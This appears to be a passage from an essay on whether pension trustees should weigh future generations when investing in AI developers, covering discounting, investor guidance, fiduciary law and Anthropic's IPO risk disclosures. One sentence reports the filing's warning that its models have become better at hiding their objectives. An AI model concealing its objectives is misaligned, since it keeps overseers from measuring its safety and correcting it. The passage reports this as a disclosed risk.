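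The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, thought that we shouldn't care less about people just because they live later. He still set δ at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive, which amounts to nearly a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, his discount rate was 1.4 per cent, at which a harm in 2100 keeps about 36 per cent of its weight.

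Stern's allowance for the chance of extinction is reasonable for a government planning a sea wall, because the wall has no effect on whether humanity survives. It is much less reasonable for an AI developer or its shareholders, because the developer's own systems may raise that chance. The more they raise it, the less weight the calculation gives to the people the developer's other products would harm in 2155.

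The trustees can allow for uncertainty without a discount rate by estimating how likely each harm is. They would do the same for a harm to living people, so this does not discriminate against anyone. A 3 per cent discount rate, by contrast, treats every harm in 2100 as if it had an 89 per cent chance of never happening, whatever the evidence.

### What investor guidance says about the long term

The Working Group's 2024 report, the UN's fullest account of what institutional investors should do about human rights, does not mention future generations. It refers to different time horizons mainly to point out that harm to people can eventually become a financial risk to the investor.

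The report tells investors to consider collective rights and names Indigenous Peoples among those who hold them. These ideas extend naturally to later people, so an investor who follows the existing guidance already has some reason to consider the descendants of Indigenous Peoples.

The Working Group also wants investors to consider both financial materiality and impact materiality. Financial materiality covers anything that could affect the value of an investment, while impact materiality covers the effects a company could have on people or the planet. If a company poisons a river, that has impact materiality even if the company never pays for it. Impact materiality doesn't depend on when the affected people are born.

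The available data would not help the trustees much. The Working Group found that the firms that sell human rights ratings to investors mostly check whether a company has a policy and whether it has been in a public controversy. Both checks cover what a company has already done, so a developer could score well while designing the flaw that appears in the 2150s.

The OECD's 2017 guidance for institutional investors applies the same approach to shareholders with small stakes. The OECD also has a complaints procedure, which has occasionally worked. After an Australian bank helped to finance a sugar refinery in Cambodia, families who had lost their land and homes to the project complained. The bank eventually paid them damages equal to its profit from the loan. But a complaint from people born in 2150 would come too late to change the design of today's AI systems.

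### Extinction in a share prospectus

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing that became public on 26 October 2026, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

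The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages for its rival SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

The length of the risk section is poor evidence of how dangerous the company's systems are. Lawyers write these sections partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned, so they have reason to include everything. But the blogger thezvi, who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, and that Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

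For due diligence, the disclosure is limited more by its purpose than by its tone. The law requires companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders' investments, a standard called financial materiality. Anthropic therefore explains that a safety incident could damage its reputation or bring stricter regulation, and so "could adversely affect our business". A harm that began in 2155 would not reduce the share price in any period a buyer cares about, so the company would have no reason to include it.

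The filing is still useful to the trustees, who can ask the company what it is doing about each danger it has described. It also means they can't claim they were unaware of the risk. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue, which is the kind of issue shareholders are supposed to deal with.

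### Fiduciary duty

Pension trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for their members rather than for themselves or a cause. The leading English case is *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). Trustees appointed by the miners' union, led by Arthur Scargill, wanted the mineworkers' pension fund to stop new investment abroad and avoid industries that competed with coal. The judge held that they had to put the interests of present and future beneficiaries first, which for a pension fund normally means their financial interests.

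English law allows a trust to benefit people who do not exist yet. A grandmother can leave money in trust for all her grandchildren, including any born after her death, and since 1958 judges have been able to approve changes to a trust on behalf of people not yet born. The trustees of the pension fund likewise have to consider a bus driver who will join in 2060 and may not have been born yet.

That driver is a future member of the fund, but most future people will never join it. If 4,000 people join each year while 130 million are born worldwide, the fund gains about one member for every 32,500 births. The trustees' duty to her does not give them a duty to people outside the fund, such as the residents of Mumbai in 2180.

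They may still be able to consider those residents. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Asking the developer questions would easily pass, since it costs very little. Selling the private stake is more doubtful. If the stake later tripled in value, the fund would have missed a gain of £80 million, or about £530 for each member. That is only 0.4 per cent of the fund's assets, but a member might reasonably object if nobody had asked her about the sale.

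In some American states, funds have less freedom to consider future generations. The Working Group counted 24 states that had adopted measures against investing on environmental, social or governance grounds by April 2024, and 14 that had adopted measures in favour. A public pension fund in one of the 24 might have to ignore later generations unless they affected its returns. The Working Group thinks many investors read their duty too narrowly, as if it covered only short-term gains.

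In a purely financial calculation, the risk of extinction gives the trustees no reason to prefer one investment to another, because no investment pays anything if everyone dies. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. Trustees who considered only relative returns could therefore buy the shares while believing that the company might kill all their members.

A catastrophe with survivors does belong in the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI-designed pandemic halves the fund's value. The expected loss is £100 million, more than the £80 million the trustees would gain if their stake in the developer tripled. Selling the stake would not protect them, because the pandemic would damage everything else they own. They would do better to keep it and press for stronger safeguards. This argument relies only on members' financial interests,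 so even a strict reading of fiduciary duty allows it, but it doesn't cover harm in the 2150s.

### Funds that invest for future generations

Some public funds have beneficiaries who are mostly unborn. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenues, is worth around $2 trillion and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Its managers describe their task as building financial wealth for future generations. To preserve the capital, the government aims to spend on average no more than the fund's expected real return, which it estimates at 3 per cent a year. Australia's Future Fund has a similar purpose.

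Each of these funds serves the future people of one country, and owes them only money. Norway has about one in every 2,400 of the world's births. Its fund could succeed completely for those children while owning companies that harm children born elsewhere.

Norway has separate ethical rules about harm done by the companies its fund invests in. An independent council can recommend that the fund sell a company's shares because of serious human rights violations, for example. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions of companies while a committee reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. He was worried about the wealth the fund was meant to pass on. The episode suggests that a fund's duty to its own country's future generations can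 make it more reluctant to give up profitable AI investments.

The Norwegian fund has put pressure on companies over AI. In 2023 it published its expectations on responsible AI and asked boards to understand and oversee how their companies use the technology. In 2024 it supported a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed with about 37.5 per cent of the vote, a high share for one that management opposed.

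Private investors can go further because they are free to risk their own money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said that it was good to have a developer focused on safety, but that funding another developer helped spread the technology. Tallinn had far more influence over a new company than our pension fund could have over an established one, and he was still unsure whether his investment had made the world safer.

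### Whether one small shareholder makes a difference

The trustees might object that the effort is pointless, because a shareholder with 0.1 per cent cannot change what a developer does. If they sell, someone else will buy the shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, and £40 million would be less than a thousandth of that.

A small shareholder's vote can sometimes decide the result. If support for a proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, a fund that moves 0.1 per cent of the votes from one side to the other has about a 1 in 200 chance of changing the outcome. That chance is well worth an afternoon's reading if the proposal would make a catastrophe less likely. But at Anthropic, the seven co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them in any ordinary vote. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust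 also elects four of the seven directors.

Derek Parfit answered this kind of objection by imagining a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself.

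The comparison with shareholders is imperfect. The torturers' acts serve only to cause pain, whereas a shareholder may sincerely hope that the company will succeed safely. A torturer who goes home also reduces the pain slightly, but a shareholder who sells is replaced by the buyer. Parfit's argument is therefore a better reason to join other shareholders in pressing for change than to sell. It also applies more strongly to the private stake than to the cloud shares, because money for a new funding round goes to the developer, while the price of a listed share usually goes to whoever sold it.

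The financial case for acting together is easier to calculate. Suppose a joint campaign would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. For a fund with £20 billion of pensions, this would be worth £20,000 to its members. For a thousand funds of that size it would be worth £20 million, so a campaign that cost £1 million would be a good investment for the group but a bad one for any single fund paying alone. A much better reason to run the campaign is that it would save about 8,000 living people on average.

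Shareholders who act together can breach competition law. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their holdings in rival coal companies to reduce output. An agreement among investors to slow every AI developer might provoke a similar claim. Asking one developer to let outsiders test its models carries less risk.

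Investors also have some leverage that doesn't depend on votes. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of Anthropic's systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise sounds firmer than the filing, which thezvi reads as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. Shareholders can ask which is the company's policy, and who decides when the company has enough confidence.

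Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware, where Anthropic was incorporated, lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how the directors have balanced profit and public purpose. They need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a fairly small pension fund could qualify. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. But "humanity" is not limited to people now alive, so shareholders could raise the interests of people born in 2150 without having to show that those people have rights.

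Counting the unborn makes the most difference to joint action in the case of the design flaw of the 2150s. All thousand funds gain from preventing an extinction in 2045, because their members would be among the dead. But none of their current members will be alive in the 2150s, so even acting together, the funds would have almost no financial reason to pay for a safer design. They would have to do it for the sake of people who will never pay them a contribution.
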